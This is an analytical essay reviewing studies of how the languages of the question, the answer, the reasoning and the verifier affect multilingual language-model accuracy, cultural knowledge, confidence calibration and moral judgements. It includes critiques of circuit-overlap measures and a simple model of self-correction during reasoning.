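Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, combined questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi with answers in each of the same six languages. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 960 questions.

On MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the question language affected accuracy far more than the answer language did. Accuracy was 19.8 points higher for English questions than for Hindi ones, but varied by only 2.6 points across the requested answer languages. The design partly guarantees this, because the models had to give a letter first and then explain it in the requested language. The 19.8-point gap is probably too high, because reviewers found major defects in up to 10 of 24 Chinese and Hindi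 items, compared with 2 of 24 English ones.

Mixing languages within a question also lowers accuracy. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 81.8% on the original English version of this test but 68.6% when the questions mixed several languages. Difficulty writing in another language probably didn't cause the drop, because the test is multiple-choice.

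TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short free answers, gives conversion a real chance to matter. The table shows how many points of accuracy English added, first for all responses and then for only those that an automatic check found to be in the requested language:

| Change | All responses | Responses in the requested language |
|---|---|---|
| English question, when the answer is in English | 21.3 | 15.2 |
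| English question, when the answer is in another language | 11.7 | 8.1 |
| English answer, when the question is in English | 17.9 | 20.6 |
| English answer, when the question is in another language | 8.3 | 13.5 |

Across all responses, the language of the question has a larger effect than the language of the answer, but the models often did not use the requested language. In a hand-checked sample from all three tests, they followed only 34% of requests for English. Among responses in the requested language, the language of the answer has the larger effect. However, this comparison leaves out almost half of the responses, and models may follow the request more often on questions that are easy for them.

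Grading may exaggerate the effect of the answer language. The language model that graded TriviaQA was stricter than human reviewers by 2 to 11 points, depending on the requested language, and it had alternative names for the right answers only in English. Translated questions may also exaggerate the effect of the question language. Even so, neither language alone explains the results. The experiment suggests that both contribute for short factual answers, while most of the gap on multiple-choice questions comes from the question language.

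The language of an instruction can matter even when the output words stay the same. Yeom and colleagues asked each model in six languages whether its own answer was correct, and always measured its confidence from the English words "True" and "False". One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. Such extreme cases were not typical, and on average the mismatch between confidence and accuracy varied by no more than four points.

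### Questions about local knowledge

The third test covered history, geography, society and celebrities, with 160 questions about the culture associated with each of the six languages. Models were right 48.5% of the time when the question and answer were in two different languages and neither was the culture's own language. Asking in the culture's own language raised this to 54.9%, answering in it to 55.4%, and doing both to 60.8%.

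Requesting a Korean answer to a French question about Korea can help, so writing in Korean is not only an obstacle. This may be because the output language helps the model find the fact, as in Fierro and colleagues' account of recall, or because Korean names are easier to write in Korean. Gains differ widely between languages. After adjusting for how well models handle each language in general, Yeom and colleagues found that using the local language for both the question and the answer added 17 to 19 points for Korean and Hindi, about 10 for Chinese and Japanese, and nothing for English.

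Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tried to change only the language of a model's reasoning. They used multiple-choice questions about local facts, written in Chinese, Korean and Arabic and translated into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 78.1% on the Korean questions and 67.6% on the English versions. Telling it to reason in Korean and answer in English raised the English score to only 69.3%.

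This instruction may not change anything inside the model, but in one case it clearly changed the text. When the English questions were about China, Gemini wrote much of its reasoning in Chinese, and its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.4%. Its accuracy with Chinese questions was 71.7%, so writing in Chinese closed about 30% of the gap. Meaning lost when Google Translate translated the questions may explain some of the rest, but the result suggests that the question language matters more than the reasoning language here.

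Commercial models differ in how the prompt's language affects the values they express. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three of them personal dilemmas set in ten countries. Naming the country in the prompt had a strong effect on all three. Using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but did not change GPT-5.4's.

### Do internal pathways follow the language or the country?

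Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, looked for the same distinction inside Gemma 2 2B. They turned 50 questions about everyday culture into unfinished statements, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". They wrote versions about seven countries and translated each version into every country's language, treating varieties such as British and American English as separate languages.

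With transcoders, they traced which features influenced one another as the model produced its answer. Each connection has a weight, and the weights in one trace add up to 1. Their measure of overlap between two traces is:

$$J=\frac{\sum_e \min(p_e,q_e)}{\sum_e \max(p_e,q_e)}$$

Here $p_e$ and $q_e$ are the weights of connection $e$ in the two traces. If each trace has half its weight on a connection they share and half on one of its own, the overlap is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

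| What the two traces compare | Overlap |
|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom, both in American English | 0.56 |
| Spain and China, both in American English | 0.43 |
| United States and Spain, both in American English | 0.19 |
| United States, in American and British English | 0.95 |
| United States, in American English and the Spanish of Spain | 0.02 |

Changing the language reduced the overlap much more than changing the country did. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model stores cultural knowledge mainly in language-dependent pathways.

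Differences in token position may explain much of this more simply. In the paper's own results for American English, pairs of countries with two-word names, such as South Korea and the United Kingdom, had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.56. Pairs with one-word names (Spain, Mexico and China) had overlaps of 0.43 to 0.54. Every pair that combined a one-word name with a two-word name fell between 0.15 and 0.19. An extra word shifts all later tokens by at least one position, and the measure probably treats the same feature at a new position as a different part of the pathway. A Spanish translation shifts almost every token, so its overlap with English could be close to zero even if the middle layers used the same features.

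The same effect might explain a result that puzzled Cho and colleagues. When the questions were in South Korean, those about North Korea overlapped by only 0.10 with those about South Korea, but by 0.35 to 0.38 with those about the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The Korean names of those three countries have two syllables, as North Korea's does.

The output language changed together with the question language, so even a perfect measure of overlap couldn't show which of the two made the difference. The traces also cover the whole network, so a low overlap score doesn't show whether the difference lies in the early or the late layers. Cho and colleagues suggest interventions as the next step.

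### Reasoning in a third language

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the question is in another language. *Language Matters* (2025) attributes this to training that rewards right answers but not the choice of language, so models end up using the language they handle best. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that forcing models to reason in the user's language lowers accuracy, although *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports some cases where reasoning in the question's language works better than reasoning in English.

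Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, kept the question and answer in the same language and varied only the language in between. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the accuracies they report on CLIKE, the collection of facts that Ifergan and colleagues used for knowledge editing:

| Question and answer language | Direct answer (%) | Reasoning in the same language (%) | Reasoning in English (%) | Reasoning in a language the model chooses (%) |
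|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 39.3 | 52.6 | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| Hebrew | 49.4 | 62.2 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Arabic | 43.3 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 64.7 |

The final answer is in Japanese in every column of the first row, so a lack of Japanese words can't explain most of the direct failures. English may help because the model recalls the fact more easily after translating the question, or because it recalls the fact either way but is better at translating a name it has already written. Lu and colleagues' small Llama model was also much better at translating a given answer than at producing one from memory.

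ECLeKTic, which tests facts documented mainly in one language, helps to separate these explanations. Reasoning in English improved accuracy by 9 points over a direct answer, while having the model consider where the fact came from and then choose a language improved it by 15. If the only problem were getting an English-like answer into another language, English should have been the best choice. The reasoning language therefore also seems to affect recall of local facts.

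Evidence for cultural questions is weaker. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models reason about each question in English and in another language, then trained them on whichever reasoning led to the better answer. On two cultural tests with English questions, Qwen3-4B improved by 4.4 and 1.9 points, and Qwen3-32B by 0.7 on each.

Ye and colleagues argue that switching languages stops helping larger models with mathematics but still helps them with culture. Their overall scores barely support this, since the 32B model's gains in mathematics, 0.5 and 0.6 points, were almost as large as its gains on culture. The cultural training may also have helped regardless of the reasoning language, since the same model improved by 1.7 points on one cultural test with reasoning switched off.

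### Moral verdicts

For moral judgements, the reasoning language seems to matter most. Li and colleagues tested nine models with every combination of English and Chinese for the dilemma and the reasoning. The share of dilemmas in which a model blamed the narrator shifted by an average of 7.2 percentage points when the reasoning language changed, and by 3.5 points when the dilemma's language changed. In the paternity test dilemma, the verdict changed with the reasoning language, whichever language the story was in.

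These figures average absolute differences, so they don't show which language made models more lenient, and random reversals inflate both. The instruction may also have changed more than the language. One version began "You are a native Chinese speaker", which could work like the persona prompts that shifted Gemma's answers in Manev's experiments. Li and colleagues ran a separate style-control experiment because of this concern.

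The result points more to an effect on the model's output than on how it reads the question, but the output here is a whole chain of reasoning. Reasoning in Chinese might change the verdict by bringing up different considerations, even if the final layers convert every word faithfully.

### Each written word becomes input

In a long chain of reasoning, each token the model generates becomes input for the next ones, so the final layers' output affects what the earlier layers process. If the final layers turn "Ottawa" into "Toronto" early in the reasoning, the middle layers will then work with "Toronto", though the model may correct the mistake later.

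Suppose the first answer a model writes down is right with probability $p$. It later abandons a right answer with probability $e$ and corrects a wrong one with probability $c$. Its final accuracy is:

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)c$$

If $p$ is 40% in Japanese and 65% in English, and $e$ and $c$ are both 1%, the final accuracies are still about 40% and 65%. If the model instead corrects half of its wrong answers, the accuracies rise to 70% and 82%, and the gap between the languages halves.

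Diskind and colleagues had models reason in a language of their choice and then in English within one response. In 99% of cases, the answer did not change after the first switch. Some of this stability is expected, because a model often gives the same answer in both languages. But separate attempts disagreed fairly often. On CLIKE, a majority vote over attempts in 13 languages was right for 72.3% of questions, while at least one attempt was right for 86.3%. A model seems to keep an answer once it has written it, so the language it is using when it first writes an answer can determine its final answer.

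This makes it hard to assign an error to one part of the network. A wrong state in the middle layers at the end of a response may result from a choice in the final layers hundreds of tokens earlier, and that choice may itself have resulted from poor recall. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cuts the reasoning short at different points and makes the model answer, which could help here. If the model already gives its eventual answer before writing any reasoning, the language of that reasoning can't have determined it. If the answer changes at a particular sentence, researchers could apply activation patching just before that sentence, while the text is still identical in both runs.
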